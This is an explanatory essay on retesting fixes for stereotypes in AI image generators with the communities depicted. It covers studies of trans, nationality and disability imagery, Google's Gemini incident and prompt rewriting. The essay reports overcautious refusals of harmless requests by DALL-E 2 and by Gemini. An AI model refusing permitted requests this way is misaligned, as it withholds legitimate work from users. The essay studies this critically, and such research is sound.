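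Defenders of scoring reply that findings without scores rarely reach developers. This is plausible, though none of these studies tests how often it happens. Developers compare many versions of a model on thousands of pictures, and Nguyen and colleagues note that intensive work with participants is hard to repeat on that scale. They suggest using people's time mainly for the definition and software for the repetition.

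The reply is most convincing when a developer is going to use an automatic score anyway. The alternative to a Community Scorer is then CLIPScore or a similar metric, which measures almost none of what the community asked for. An imperfect score based on one well-informed person's views is better, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean the community approves.

Much of the flattening comes from how researchers combine judgements, which they can change. An auditor could count the canes with red tape and report the number without calling them right or wrong. For overall ratings, two members who disagree could each train a scorer, and the pictures on which the scorers differ most would be good ones to take to the next workshop. This would roughly double the rating work, but 300 ratings take little time compared with the three months it took to build a library.

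## Checking proposed fixes with the people depicted

Developers can keep changing a model until its score improves, but the people depicted may still reject the new pictures or even prefer the old ones.

### Fixes that people liked less than no change

In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) began by comparing pictures from DALL-E mini, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their 231 prompts included "Transgender woman at a corporate event" and similar requests without the word "transgender". Six annotators labelled 984 of the pictures.

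The annotators saw nudity in 12% of the pictures for trans prompts and 14% of those for "two-spirit", a term for some Indigenous North American gender identities. Both rates were significantly higher than for prompts that just mentioned a man, woman or person. Flags appeared in 18% of the pictures for "queer". The models often rendered "two-spirit" literally as two people, in a rough imitation of traditional clothing.

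The developers' existing safeguards didn't solve the problem. Stable Diffusion blocked some pictures, most often for the term "transgender", but still produced graphic nudity. DALL-E 2 refused several requests for a smiling transgender or cisgender person stroking a dog, though it accepted the request when it specified only a man or woman.

The researchers then asked 35 non-cisgender people to rate seven proposals from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 7 (extremely satisfied), where 4 was neutral.

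| Proposal | Mean rating | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Train on more pictures of non-cisgender people | 5.3 | Representative pictures are hard to gather, and collecting them could put people at risk |
| Change nothing | 3.5 | The stereotypes continue |
| Warn that the picture might be offensive | 3.0 | The warning implies that being trans is offensive |
| Ignore non-cisgender terms but add a flag, pin or symbol | 2.8 | The label singles people out |
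| Ignore non-cisgender terms and say so in a warning | 2.7 | People still disappear from the pictures |
| Ignore all gender terms | 2.5 | The model may default to one gender, and users lose a useful function |
| Ignore only non-cisgender terms | 2.0 | Erasure, and treating people as outsiders |

Respondents rated five of the six changes lower than changing nothing. The least popular was deleting "transgender" from the prompt. The model then receives the same request as for any other woman, so the rates of nudity and flags that annotators counted should be the same apart from chance. A developer who looked only at those rates could have chosen this change.

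Some respondents considered a warning acceptable for now, while others saw potential in a symbol because the model would no longer have to show someone's identity through their looks.

Ungless and colleagues also interviewed four of the respondents, who feared that warning labels would lead the public to associate their community with offensiveness. One said that "not being represented is a way to quash us". The interviewees wanted their community involved throughout development, and pictures that reflect how people express gender around the world. Some survey respondents suggested letting users edit a finished picture, for example to change how someone expresses their gender, which would give users more control but leave the model's default pictures unchanged.

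Ungless, who belongs to the community, was still surprised by how strongly people rejected the proposals, according to Queer in AI's *Don't ask DALL-E to Draw Trans People* (2023). In the same interview, Ungless warned that even the most popular proposal, using more data, could simply mean more pictures of the same few situations, such as Indigenous people in religious dress.

The respondents rated descriptions of fixes, so nobody knows what they would have thought of the resulting pictures. All were somewhat familiar with AI, 30 of the 35 were white, and nearly all lived in Western countries. None of the four interviewees was a trans woman, although the researchers had found that the models often gave trans women stereotypically masculine features.

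### A lower stereotype score without a clear preference

Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, tested a fix on actual pictures. They gave DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core 100 prompts about nationalities, occupations and adjectives, such as "a photo of a Bangladeshi person". GPT-4o then answered a list of yes-or-no questions about whether the pictures reinforced negative stereotypes, for example through clothing, age or background. The Social Stereotype Index is the share of "yes" answers:

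SSI = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Each x is 1 if the stereotype is present and 0 if it isn't, and N is the number of questions. There are 12 questions for nationalities, so three "yes" answers give a score of 0.25.

GPT-4o also rewrote the prompts to reduce stereotypes, and the same three models generated new pictures.

| Type of prompt | Original SSI | SSI after rewriting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
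| Nationality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% |
| Occupation | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Adjective | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% |

These reductions are large, but GPT-4o both rewrote the text and labelled it, and it may be especially good at removing the details it notices. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its labels and found about 88% accurate. However, most of the answers were "no", especially after rewriting, so GPT-4o could score well even if it missed many of the details.

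The index also counts every question equally, so a new background can lower the score even if the person stays the same. The rewritten prompt for "a musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, but at a public concert. Dietitians were still all women, and furious people all men.

The rewritten prompt for "a Bangladeshi person" described someone confident and smartly dressed in a city. Offices and city streets replaced markets and rural scenes in the images. Barve and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can remove cultural detail along with the stereotype. A Bangladeshi participant might welcome the office setting or might object that it could be in any country.

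The researchers interviewed 17 people and asked each to compare nine pairs of picture sets. The interviewees preferred the rewritten version in 72 comparisons and the original in 66, and were undecided in the other 15. The index had fallen by more than half, but a lead of six comparisons could easily be due to chance. Interviewees said they wanted diversity, but they often found the familiar stereotype closer to what they expected.

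Barve and colleagues recruited these interviewees on Reddit and selected them for variety, without matching them to the groups in the pictures. All 17 lived in the United States. Nine identified as Black, six as Asian and two as white. One East Asian interviewee was unsure what Bangladeshis look like, so she thought of her Indian friends and expected dark skin and facial hair.

Her preference is useful to a company that wants to know what customers expect, but it can't show whether Bangladeshis would accept either picture. Preferences can also change when people see an alternative. One man said the light-skinned, Western-looking people shown for "a beautiful person" matched his expectations, but then preferred the more varied set.

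### Helping users choose better pictures

Developers can also leave the model as it is and help users recognise stereotypes. Mack and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 103 American adults, who imagined preparing a presentation about people with disabilities. Each participant rated ten DALL-E 3 pictures, eight of which contained stereotypes, and then rated them again. Before the second round, some read a one-page lesson on four groups of stereotypes drawn from the 2024 focus groups. Some saw feedback from a language model, GPT-4o mini, under each picture, and others had both the lesson and the feedback or neither.

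The lesson made people less willing to use the stereotyped pictures. Average willingness fell by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, from 3.8 to 3.2 among those who had only the lesson. The lesson didn't significantly change how well people thought the pictures represented disability, although those ratings also tended to fall. Participants became less confident in their own judgement, perhaps because they realised how complicated the subject was. They gave their second ratings straight after the lesson, so the effect might not last.

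The AI feedback had no significant effect on average. It missed the stereotypes in 17 of the study's 40 stereotyped pictures and wrongly flagged two of the other ten. People changed their ratings in line with the feedback 55% of the time when it missed a stereotype and 51% of the time when it raised a false alarm. Some ratings might have changed anyway, since everyone was reconsidering their answers, but some participants' comments show that they relied on the feedback. One lowered the rating of a picture without stereotypes by three points because of the AI's advice.

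A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. But people who don't know the subject would still struggle to spot the remaining ones, and those are the people the feedback is meant to help.

The 35 disabled participants tended to rate stereotyped pictures lower than the 65 nondisabled participants did, both before and after the interventions. The other three preferred not to say whether they were disabled. Mack and colleagues considered the sample too small for a statistical comparison. Disabled participants also didn't necessarily have the disability shown in the picture. Only four participants had a mobility disability and only one was blind or visually impaired, so nearly everyone who judged a picture of a blind person could see well.

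Many participants wanted the subject to "look" disabled because the presentation was about disability. "The wheel chair was all I needed to make my decision," one wrote. Others looked for sign language, or a book with the name of the condition on its cover. Some thought a realistic picture had to show suffering or dependence. One interviewee believed disabled people need help, so he objected to a picture of a disabled man using a computer by himself.

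But some people with the condition shown also wanted the pictures to include visible signs of difficulty. A participant with chronic fatigue liked a picture of a tired-looking woman at the post office, because she knew how hard such an errand could be. In the ten follow-up interviews, a woman with PTSD kept generating pictures until she got one that showed the anger and stress she knew from experience. The AI feedback flagged sadness and pity, but she disagreed. A filter that removed every unhappy face would have rejected her picture.

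Knowing what to ask for doesn't help if the model can't draw it. Another interviewee once had a blind client who put a finger inside a glass to feel when it was full. The interviewee asked the model for a picture of this, but five attempts failed. "Maybe it's not a thing," she concluded, doubting what she had learned from her client.

### When Gemini added diversity in the wrong place

Google's Gemini app shows how a fix for one problem can cause another. In February 2024, Google added a feature that generated pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes how users soon found that the feature drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people. Google suspended the feature on 22 February, about three weeks after its launch.

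The next day, Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts that "should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far too cautious and refused harmless requests.

The original aim of showing a varied set of people was reasonable, because someone who asks for football players hasn't specified their ethnicity. An audit that used only open prompts like this would probably have recorded an improvement. It would also have needed prompts in which history or the user's own words determine who should appear in order to catch the failure.

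Anyone who knows some history can tell that a picture of a Black Nazi soldier is an error, but Black participants could explain what it means to see people like themselves in the uniform of a regime that persecuted them. The refusals affected a different group from the ones the tuning was meant to include, so showing the new pictures only to the groups it was meant to include could have missed this problem.

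Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff "robust evals and red-teaming", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but didn't say whether the people depicted would take part.

### What image generators disclose about rewriting

A fix may be in the image model or in software that rewrites prompts, and companies reveal only part of what that software does. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, about its DALL-E 3 service, gives "more diverse and higher-quality images" as a goal. Users couldn't turn rewriting off, but they received the rewritten prompt. The service could rewrite the same prompt differently each time. Microsoft retired the model in March 2026.

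According to Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, Imagen 3 and 4 rewrote prompts by default, but developers could turn this off. The service returned the new prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. Google discontinued this way of using Imagen in June 2026 and recommended Gemini instead, according to software documentation on cljdoc. For Gemini 3 Pro Image, Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana)* mentions a default "Thinking" process that refines the composition before generating the picture. So even when there is no separate rewriter, an auditor can't assume that the prompt goes straight to the image model.

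OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide to its GPT Image 2.5 models, describes two ways for developers to request an image. In the Responses API, a chat model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance" and returns the revised version. In the Image API, the developer sends the prompt directly to a chosen image model. An auditor could get a rough idea of what the chat model's revision changes by running the same prompts both ways.

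A returned prompt shows the rewriter's output but not its instructions. A developer could change those instructions without renaming the image model.

### How to retest a fix

A retest after a change can be fairly short:

1. Run the original prompts again, word for word and with the same settings. Generate at least 300 new pictures per prompt and save any rewritten prompts.
2. Count the feature that participants objected to, using the same definition as before.
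3. Show the original participants a mix of old and new pictures in random order, without saying which are which. Start with open questions, then ask whether the change resolves their complaint.
4. Repeat the session with new participants from the same group, who haven't spent an earlier session looking for this problem.
5. Test prompts about other groups and prompts where the context determines who should appear. Ask people from any newly affected group to judge the results, and record refusals.
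6. Tell participants what changed and report the objections that remain.

Suppose a developer tries to reduce the number of outdoor lessons in pictures of "a teacher in Accra" by adding "in a modern classroom" to every prompt about teachers. Outdoor lessons fall from 120 in 300 pictures to 12, so the fix appears to work.

Seven of the 12 original participants had objected to the setting. Five of them are satisfied with the new pictures, and the other two still object because the classrooms look American, with lockers along the walls. Nobody who accepted the old pictures objects to the new ones. If opinions were equally likely to change in either direction, all five changes would go the same way about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

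A new participant who taught under a tree asks why the images now show almost no schools like hers. In the wider test, the prompt "a swimming teacher in Lisbon" now produces a teacher at a whiteboard, with no pool. The developer should remove the added words, try another fix, such as training the model on more varied pictures of Ghanaian schools, and then retest.
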